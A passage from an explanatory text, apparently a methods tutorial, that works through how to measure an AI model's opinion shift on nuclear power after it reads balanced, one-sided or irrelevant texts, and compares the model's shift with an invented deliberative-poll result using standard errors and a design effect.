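| Four arguments against | 3.1 |

All the texts have the same length. The first two scores differ by 0.1, which gives an idea of how much the average varies by chance. The irrelevant text, perhaps an article about chess, adds another 0.1. Since any text might have that effect, the researcher subtracts the irrelevant-text score from the other three:

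shift after balanced text = 5.7 − 6.2 = −0.5

shift after arguments for = 8.4 − 6.2 = +2.2

shift after arguments against = 3.1 − 6.2 = −3.1

Using the no-text score instead would have given a balanced shift of only −0.3.

The two one-sided conditions differ by 8.4 − 3.1 = 5.3 points, more than half the scale, so whoever chooses what this model reads can largely determine which side it takes. The arguments against nuclear power moved it further than the arguments for, but it also had more room to move down. It moved up by 2.2 of the 3.8 points available above 6.2 (58%) and down by 3.1 of the 6.2 points available below (50%). The larger downward shift is therefore weak evidence that the case against nuclear power is stronger or that the model prefers that side.

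The balanced score can also be compared with the midpoint of the one-sided scores:

midpoint = (8.4 + 3.1) ÷ 2 = 5.75

balanced score − midpoint = 5.7 − 5.75 = −0.05

The balanced text contains half of each case, so if each argument adds a fixed amount, the text should move the model by half of +2.2 and half of −3.1, to 5.75. The actual score is almost the same, so the model appears to give both cases their usual weight when it reads them together. A score near 8 or near 3 would have meant that the model was giving one case much more weight than the other.

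A model that followed whichever side came last would also average 5.75, scoring 8.4 in half of the runs and 3.1 in the other half. The researcher can tell the difference by looking at the separate runs. If the scores cluster around 6, the model is combining the two cases. If they split between 8 and 3 according to the order, it is following the last side it read.

### Which scores have a human counterpart

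Only some of these figures correspond to anything in a deliberative poll:

| Measure | Model's result | Counterpart in a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | +0.1 | Change in a control group that only takes the surveys |
| Irrelevant text, compared with no text | +0.2 | None |
| Balanced shift | −0.5 | Participants' net shift, minus the control group's |
| Each side alone | +2.2 and −3.1 | None |
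| Gap between the sides | 5.3 | None |
| Balanced score minus midpoint | −0.05 | None |

The first two measures don't need a human standard. The right shift on both is zero, because neither a repeated question nor an article about chess is a reason to change position on nuclear power. Comparing the one-sided shifts, the gap and the midpoint with those of people would take a separate experiment in which some people read only one side.

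That leaves the balanced shift. In an equally invented poll, 500 participants moved by −0.9 points relative to a control group of 800. Compared with that single figure, the model's −0.5 gives a magnitude ratio of 0.56, and it seems to have moved too little. But another random sample would have produced a slightly different result. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points in both groups, the uncertainty is:

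standard error = √(2.5² ÷ 500 + 2.5² ÷ 800) ≈ 0.14

95% range = −0.9 ± 2 × 0.14, or about −1.2 to −0.6

This calculation treats the participants as independent, which they aren't, because people in the same discussion group hear the same conversation. With groups of 13 and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the changes of people in the same group, the participants' part of the variance is multiplied by 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2. The range widens to about −1.3 to −0.5, which puts the model's shift at its edge. The magnitude ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.

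A larger source of uncertainty than sampling is that the human shift covers the whole event, while the model only read the balanced text. If reading accounted for the whole human shift, the target is near −0.9 and the model may have moved too little. If reading had no effect on people, as in New Haven and Tanzania, the target is zero and the model moved too far. Because the same score could be too small or too large a shift, the poll can support only a broad range, from about −1.3 to slightly above zero. A shift of −4 or +2 would be well outside that range and a good reason to examine what in the text had moved the model.
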